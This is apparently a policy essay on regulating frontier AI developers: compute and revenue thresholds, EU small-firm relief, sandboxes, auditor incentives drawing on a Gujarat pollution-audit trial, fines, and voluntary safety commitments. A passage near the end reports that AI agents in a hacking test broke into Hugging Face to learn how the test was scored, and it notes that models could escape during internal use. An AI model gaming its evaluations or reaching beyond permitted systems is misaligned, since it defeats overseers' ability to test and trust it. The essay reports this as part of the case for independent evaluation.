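Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

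6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for heavier duties, but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks in Europe, but would have no duties under the American frontier laws. It would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold with the same number of parameters.

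Developers choose both numbers before training, so they can predict which duties will apply. Under AGORA's text of California's SB 53, the officials who review the definitions must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it.

The formula is only a rough guide. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that training after the main run took perhaps 10–20% of total compute, and that many observers expected this share to grow. If the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, the model stays below the American threshold if later training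 makes up 5% of the total but exceeds it at 20%. Legislators also have to decide whether to count failed runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. If states decide differently, they could disagree about whether the same model is a frontier model.

### One startup under four sets of rules

Suppose a startup has spent $1.5 billion on AI development and earned only $40 million in revenue over the past three years, and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

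| Rules | Test for the fuller duties | What the startup owes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months | A report on the model, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | A report on the model, incident reports |
| ARI blueprint | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Everything, if it spent that much |
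| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | All the duties on general-purpose models, if it sells in Europe |

The startup gets only the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act because its revenue is $10 million short of the large tier. The threshold counts revenue over three years, so if the startup had earned $40 million in each year, the $120 million total would put it in the large tier, which requires a safety framework and a yearly audit. Even in the lowest tier, the commerce secretary could stop its model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, because that power covers any frontier developer, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

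The startup would probably face full duties under ARI's blueprint, which has no revenue test. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for a chip, 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $67 million if the chips ran at full speed. Training runs usually reach less than half of that speed, so the cost would exceed $130 million. But the spending test counts only the past year's spending. A company that trained a dangerous model two years ago and now spends $80 million a year on training would apparently no longer meet it, even if it still sold the model.

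Revenue is the weakest of these tests. It measures whether a company can afford compliance, but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company can also keep its revenue low by giving its model away. Spending is harder to keep low while building a frontier model, but the rules must carefully define which spending counts. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company just below it could move into a tier with heavier duties by doing more safety work.

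### Staying just below the line

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that French firms bunch just below that size. They argued that the laws keep some productive firms smaller than they would otherwise be.

An AI law could have a similar effect. Suppose becoming a "large" developer under SB 53 costs a company $5 million a year, and the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Once its annual revenue passes $500 million, it needs about $25 million in extra revenue to pay for compliance. A company that could reach $510 million would make more profit by stopping at $499 million. If the duties came in five steps costing $1 million each, the company would need only $5 million in extra revenue to pay for each step. This is the main argument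 for tiered duties, although each extra tier adds another threshold for lawyers to dispute.

Bunching by revenue is probably a smaller problem for AI companies than for French manufacturers. A company whose revenue doubles every year would go from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, and its investors would be unlikely to want it to stop growing. Developers can limit their compute much more easily. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could train it on 41 trillion tokens instead of 42 trillion, stay below 10^26 operations, and lose almost no capability.

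A company could also split in two so that neither half reaches the threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), and the FRONTIER Act counts their spending too. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already use similar tests, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. That seems right for a sham subsidiary, but it is less clear for a startup that gets most of its money and chips from a large company with a minority stake, which may not legally control it.

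### Dangerous models that need little compute

As training becomes more efficient, some developers will fall below the thresholds without trying to. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's small o3-mini model, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out and was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A user can also get more from a small model by running it longer on each question or by running hundreds of copies together, and none of this counts as training.

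Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer asks a powerful model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of these answers takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to trigger the EU's basic documentation duties but less than 1/500 of the American threshold.

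Counting the compute used to generate the answers wouldn't close this gap. If the larger model uses 1 trillion parameters for each token, generating 1 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, only a fiftieth of 10^26. Counting all the compute used to train the larger model would close the gap, but would also cover any startup that trained on a few thousand of its answers. Requiring the large developer to watch for customers who collect answers in very large volumes may work better, but it wouldn't help with an open-weight model, which anyone can run privately.

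Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes even less compute. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of its original training compute. That may be enough to remove its safeguards. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act seems not to cover a startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act puts a duty on the original developer of a frontier model rather than on everyone who fine-tunes it. Covering everyone would include thousands of harmless projects, such as a clinic that teaches a model its own abbreviations. If releasing a model's weights calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the release counts as a substantial modification, and the developer must publish a new report. A large developer would have to include its risk assessments. Placing the duty on the original developer is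 sensible because it knows the model best and can still decide not to release it. But a report doesn't stop anyone from removing the safeguards afterwards.

### Thresholds for companies and for capabilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by covering companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law's duties would apply to all of a covered company's risky activities, including work on small models like o3-mini and practices that have little to do with any one model, such as how the company guards a secret training method or checks new employees.

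Companies also change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to revise this threshold less often. And officials wouldn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. They could require the company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models.

This approach can leave a gap. The sample wording wouldn't cover the startup in the example if it spent its $1.5 billion evenly, at $500 million a year, even though its model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose a lower figure. But no spending threshold would solve the harder problem that dangerous capabilities may spread to many developers far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no very good answer to it.

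A capability-based threshold would cover any developer whose model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen, however little the model cost to train. ARI's blueprint would eventually move to a definition of this kind. But capabilities are hard to measure, especially during training, when some of the risks first appear. A startup would have to pay for tests to learn whether it was exempt. It would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring it under the law.

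Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines the approaches, with thresholds for compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It would exempt startups by revenue or by research spending. The choice matters because the startup in the example would look small by its revenue of $40 million but large by its spending of $1.5 billion.

A spending threshold seems best for expensive duties such as audits, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions on AI can afford an auditor. For cheap duties, it would be useful to add a capability test, under which a developer of any size that learns its model is dangerous could be required to report the danger and fix it. SB 53 currently only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents with models below its threshold.

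### What the EU gives small firms

The EU's relief mostly helps firms that make high-risk products, such as hiring software. It would do little for the developer of the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, whose duties come from the separate rules on general-purpose models.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, can use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and the private bodies that assess some high-risk products must accept it. These enterprises also get priority in supervised trials and lower limits on fines. For most violations, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A firm with €10 million in revenue therefore risks at most €300,000.

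The 2026 revision extended much of this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a technology trade group that had lobbied for the change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists benefits including simpler documents, lighter expectations for quality management, priority in trials and the limits on fines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the change was made because firms that outgrow the small-firm definition suddenly face rules meant for large ones. The change should reduce the clustering of firms just below 250 employees, though it creates a new threshold at 750.

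The simplified quality management system may be the most valuable relief. The revision extended it from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized firms. Quality management accounted for most of the gap between the low and high estimates of the Act's cost, so simplifying it should save an unprepared startup more than a shorter form would.

Most of this relief keeps the safety duty in place, as the relief for toy workshops did. It also has a similar weakness, since simpler paperwork gives an inspector less to check. The number of employees is a poor guide to risk for software, because a firm of 40 people can sell a hiring tool that screens a million applicants.

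### Do sandboxes attract startups?

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator started the first one for financial technology in 2016. Under the AI Act, the firm and the regulator agree on a plan, the firm develops and tests its system, and the regulator writes a final report on the trial and its lessons. The regulator can suspend or end the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

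Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that the benefits of a sandbox are large enough to attract many firms. Regulators can't fine a firm under the AI Act if it follows the sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith. But other laws still apply, with a narrow exception for some uses of personal data, and anyone harmed by the test can sue. The final report doesn't certify that the product complies. Assessors must take it into account, which should speed up their work, but they can still reach their own conclusion. The firm also reveals its trade secrets and mistakes to officials who may be dealing with its competitors.

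The early evidence from Spain is more encouraging, because more firms applied than there were places. Spain's first call for applications was open for about a month around the start of 2025 and drew 44 applications. Officials chose 12, including tools for credit scoring, age verification and matching freelancers with projects. But 44 is a small number for a whole country, and we can't tell from it whether the chosen firms reached the market sooner.

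Sandboxes have a longer record in finance. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology where regulators had opened one, although governments may open sandboxes where the industry is already growing. Policymakers reported mixed results on competition. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms that get in. Spain plans to help other firms by publishing the technical guides from its trials.

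*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends the AI Act's sandboxes as places where firms and regulators reduce uncertainty together and rules still apply. That is right about the law, but 27 countries will run their own sandboxes, and Ahern warns that firms may choose the most lenient. Many startups will also have to wait, because the revision moved the deadline for each country to have a working sandbox from August 2026 to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The revision also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller firms.

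### Protection for following a standard

A startup without lawyers would often prefer a clear list of steps to a trial scheme. The AI Act offers one by presuming that high-risk systems comply if they follow the official European standards. A broader version, called a safe harbour, would protect a firm from penalties if it followed an approved standard.

Such protection depends on the quality of the standard. Suppose the approved test for pathogen risk is 100 hours of attack by experts, then somebody publishes a trick that defeats the same safeguards in an hour. A startup that had passed the old test could keep selling its model with full protection. Industry bodies write the European standards, and large companies can more easily spare staff to take part. The standards are also late, which is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

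ARI rejects safe harbours. Under its blueprint, neither compliance nor a good examination result would protect a developer from liability, but a developer that corrected its own filing errors in good faith would not be penalised for them. Anthropic's framework would give companies 30 days to fix a violation. That is reasonable for a startup that has filed the wrong form, but far too long for a dangerous model that is already on sale.

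Like the EU's sandboxes, a narrower safe harbour could protect a startup from fines but not from claims by people it injures. However, a startup with little money can't pay large damages, so the protection should also end as soon as the startup learns of a danger that the standard misses.

### Free tests for small developers

Designing a safety test often accounts for much of its cost. Suppose a good test for pathogen risk costs $3 million to design and $20,000 to run. If 100 developers each designed and ran their own, they would spend about $300 million in total, whereas a public body could design one test and run it for all of them for $5 million. The public body could also lend small firms computing power and artificial data, as Ahern suggests sandboxes might do.

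Developers can train a model to pass a test if they know the questions, so the public body would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Questions about pathogens have to be secret anyway, because a good list of them could help somebody make a pathogen. The public body would also need enough staff to test models without delaying releases, since delays would hurt startups most.

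Free tests would make a capability-based threshold more practical. A startup wouldn't have to pay to find out whether the law covered it, and if the law required small developers to submit their most capable models, they couldn't avoid finding out by skipping the tests. The testers could start with models that did unusually well for their size on ordinary public benchmarks, which would catch some efficient and distilled models that compute thresholds miss. The testers would still miss a developer who published a model's weights before anyone had tested it.

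## Who checks that developers meet the floor?

A regulator can check whether a developer meets the floor by sending its own examiners, licensing private firms to inspect, placing outside evaluators inside the company, or relying on the company's reports and punishing false ones. Most proposals combine these methods. The federal proposals would cover only frontier developers, while California's new laws on auditors apply to audits of AI systems of any size.

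Checkers can examine whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which ARI calls compliance, or whether the framework is good enough, which it calls adequacy. In the earlier pathogen example, an auditor can establish compliance by finding records of 100 hours of expert attack. It is much harder to judge adequacy, which here means whether 100 hours is enough. ARI would never let private firms decide adequacy, but the FRONTIER Act would have them assess it for the largest developers.

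### Four ways to look inside a developer

Under ARI's blueprint, government examiners would do all the checking at first. After a developer files its framework, one team would test its models against the federal standards and the danger levels in the framework. These tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger level and the company has done nothing about it. Another team would inspect how the company works, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks, and could find that the company never ran its tests. Incident reports and whistleblowers could trigger extra examinations. The banking precedent is only partly encouraging, because examiners were lenient with Silicon Valley Bank.

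The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private firms. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules for independent verification organisations. An applicant would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Each very large developer would choose and pay a licensed verifier and give it access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The auditor who checks a middle-tier developer each year would have to be competent but wouldn't need a licence, according to the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

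Amodei's November principles would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They could presumably try models that the company uses only internally, read raw test results, and ask an engineer why the team abandoned a test. A visiting auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have an intermediate level of access, because they could question staff and use company systems, but the company could restrict note-taking and copying. However, an embedded evaluator may come to see the risks as the company's engineers do. A company can also end voluntary access after a harsh report, so a law would need to guarantee access and specify who receives the findings.

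California's SB 53 relies mainly on self-reporting, backed by fines and whistleblower protections. This is cheap, but the state learns mostly what companies choose to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's own expert report gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence. Whistleblowers help most when a rule is clear enough for an employee to recognise a violation, but many developers' frameworks are vague.

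### California's rules for auditors

California has started to regulate AI safety auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors.

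The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming a verification organisation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

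Developers don't have to hire one of these verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer gets a small benefit from an audit that follows one of the standards, because a court must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from the model.

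In a more ambitious earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum. Customers could then have seen which developers exceeded the minimum, as competition above a floor requires.

AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors from January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The ban covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do may therefore not have to register. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

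Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the rule would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers dropped this. Auditors who hope to be hired after the audit therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, although Lehane would prefer a federal requirement with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step and that safety audits work best against a defined standard. California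 doesn't yet have such a standard for catastrophic risk.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### When the developer pays

SB 813 lets a company pay the verifier that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules for auditors. These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but a developer that gets a bad report can still hire a different verifier or auditor the next year.

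Suppose a verifier has four clients, each paying $5 million a year, and would lose one of them by writing an honest but harsh report. A lenient report has a 10% chance of being exposed, in which case the verifier would lose its licence and a year's income of $20 million. The harsh report then costs the verifier $5 million, while the lenient one costs an expected $2 million. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 25%.

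Supporters of private verification expect competition to improve verifiers' work. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that verifiers will build up track records, and that no developer wants one known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but developers may also avoid verifiers known to be strict.

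Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, wants verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes" and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails. This would work well for common failures, but a careless verifier of catastrophic risks could have a clean record for years only because no catastrophe had happened.

The Transparency Coalition points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. Auditors therefore have a lot to lose, but that didn't keep Andersen from failing at Enron. Having a company's own employees do the checking can be worse, as the FAA found with the 737 MAX.

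### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Heavily polluting factories there already had to hire and pay an auditor each year to measure their pollution.

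Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

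The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

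Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty.

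The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't tell which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

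### Would it work for AI?

Most of the American proposals rely on safeguards that Gujarat had before the trial, such as certification and the threat of removal. Only ARI's blueprint adopts most of what the trial added.

| | Who chooses the checker | How the checker is paid | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | By the factory | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | Flat fee from a central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
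| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | By the developer | The state, which can remove verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | The developer | By the developer | The Under Secretary, who oversees licences |
| ARI blueprint, final phase | The developer chooses one, the government assigns another | From a fund run by the regulator | Government examiners, for a share of the work |

ARI would reach that final phase gradually. Government examiners would first work alone, then alongside one verifier chosen by the developer for each type of risk. Two private verifiers would take over most compliance work only where the regulator had certified that enough qualified firms existed. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, so a lenient verifier would risk being exposed by a stricter one.

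ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. The cap would be difficult to apply in such a small market. If four developers need verifiers and all pay the same, even a firm that works for all four gets 25% of its verification income from each. A 10% cap would exclude every firm without substantial income from other work.

A second team should be able to repeat an auditor's work for some AI tests. If the developer keeps the exact version of the model, the team can run the same test and compare scores, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. A judgement that a framework is adequate is harder to check, because two honest experts can disagree about it. The trial's evidence therefore supports using private verifiers to check compliance more than adequacy, which is how ARI divides the work.

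### A million dollars a day

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day is small relative to OpenAI's revenue. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, so the fine for one violation would take less than 2% of each day's revenue. A large developer that failed to register would owe only $10,000 a day, about 0.02% of OpenAI's daily revenue.

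Several violations at once would cost more. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which is probably the greater threat to a rich company because it couldn't just pay and carry on as before.

Neither threat matters much if nobody discovers the violation. Suppose a company skips a required test for a year and has a 5% chance of getting caught. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $365 million, but the expected fine is only about $18 million, or eight hours of revenue at the 2025 rate. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would increase the expected fine as much as multiplying the fine by ten. It would also let the regulator stop more of the dangerous work.

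To detect a skipped test, a regulator has to know that the model exists, even if only the company's employees use it. The regulator also needs a full record of the tests, including those that the company abandoned or repeated until the model passed, and proof that the tested version is the one in use. It needs to see what managers did with the results, too. For reports on automated research, ARI would use figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use without human direction, rather than the company's own estimates of how much work those systems do.

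People outside the company can help check too. Lehane wants developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems or data their models break into during development or testing. The organisation could then compare the developer's account with its own records.

### Staff and tests

Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners because a market for independent private ones doesn't yet exist. Governments are short of examiners too. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI. Reliable headcounts for America's CAISI are harder to find.

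As a rough estimate, suppose five developers each produce six important model versions a year, and examiners check each version for ARI's five types of risk. That makes 150 examinations. If each takes four people one month, the regulator needs 50 full-time examiners. At $400,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, which is little compared with the revenue of the companies they would examine. Persuading 50 experts to work for the government would be harder, so ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

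A government that delegates audits to private verifiers still needs staff to oversee them. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have required CAISI's director to license the verifiers and receive their reports on audits twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency responsible for the state's auditor registry estimated that a 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

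Even a well-staffed regulator would have to rely on imperfect tests. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might reveal an ability the test missed. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If users make a million attempts, about 1,000 will succeed.

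Models can also interfere with their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to do this mainly to learn how the test was scored. A model that has this information may pass a test without being safe, so examiners have to protect the test from the model as well as from the developer.

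Testing just before release can also be too late. ARI says there is already evidence that models can become dangerously capable while only their developers are using them. An examiner who first sees a model just before launch would miss the months in which it could have escaped or helped build its successor.

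## Can voluntary commitments do the same work?

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Illinois, the first state to require such audits, won't do so until January 2028. Voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than laws, but it is less clear that companies keep them once they become expensive.

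Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that sign them, and most signers have been frontier developers or other large technology firms. The commitments have therefore never covered all developers, or even all frontier developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, did not sign the main international commitment.

### The Race to the Top

Companies can revise voluntary commitments quickly. If someone publishes a trick that defeats a company's safeguards, the company can promise a better test the next day, while a regulator might need months to amend a rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of meeting the same commitment and can pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble. They can also follow one approach across countries with different laws.

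Some voluntary commitments have become law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, as several already had, and California later required large developers to publish them. Without the voluntary frameworks, legislators would have had to invent the contents themselves.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition spreads good practices. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and "market-like forces" push the others to copy it. He says the term doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

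Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Recruiting pressure partly addresses the problem that customers can't see most safety work, because engineers can see much more of it and laboratories compete hard to hire them. But this pressure only works for practices that candidates care about enough to turn down another job, and the evidence for it is one executive's account of his own recruiting. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He describes a tension in his own strategy, since a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the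 whole field by staying ahead.

### Three report cards

Researchers have scored the companies' record in three ways. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises made to the White House, mostly in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, whether or not they had promised them.

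| | What they scored | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators | OpenAI, 83% | Average, 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies on 37 indicators | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D- | Mistral, F |

For the White House promises, two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The 53% average could be too low, because a company that did the work but didn't publish anything about it got a zero, even though only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. It could also be too high, because many companies with no models that produced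 audio or images got full marks for watermarking them. The scores also don't show whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done without the promises.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models at all, and others may have withheld details for security reasons. Still, companies seem to have kept the promises that suited their business more reliably than the others.

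Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers did better because the promises were closer to their existing business. If so, a single list of promises is a poor fit for smaller and more specialised firms. The researchers recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role, much as a tiered law would.

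Vague wording also made the promises hard to break. The companies promised to protect children, for instance, without saying what that required. Meta earned the point for this promise by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research group SaferAI, judged companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. They took their criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which partly explains the low scores. Frameworks lost marks for phrases like "may consider", and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Six companies that had made the Seoul promise had published no framework. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest.

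The study contains some evidence against a strong Race to the Top. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, it would score 75%, while the median was 20%. So on many of these points, at least one company had already written a decent provision, and most rivals hadn't copied it. The frameworks were still young, so copying may be slow. But some companies weakened theirs. xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the one for hacking. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, had no such thresholds.

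The Future of Life Institute campaigns for slower AI development, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company therefore loses marks for disagreeing with the institute. However, seven outside experts assigned the grades, and two indicators out of 37 can't explain why no company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

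Mistral, a French company, came last even though Europe has the most demanding law, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the EU began to enforce its duties on general-purpose models. The institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the prospect of a law improved the frameworks, although the institute still thinks they have "weak teeth".

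### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks, to stop training or releasing more powerful models if their dangers outran its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, a new version of the policy dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The careful company would be in the same position as the developer in the earlier table that tests while its rival skips testing, and earns 50.

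The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some companies made them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its pledge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way. Karpf points out that Amodei's worries haven't delayed the company's plan to sell shares to the public.

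The critics are right that the promise was unreliable. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hand the lead to a rival, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that case. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot check what it believes. Still, revising the promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it when it applies. Anthropic's reasoning is also a good argument for a binding rule, because the rule would stop its rivals at the same time.

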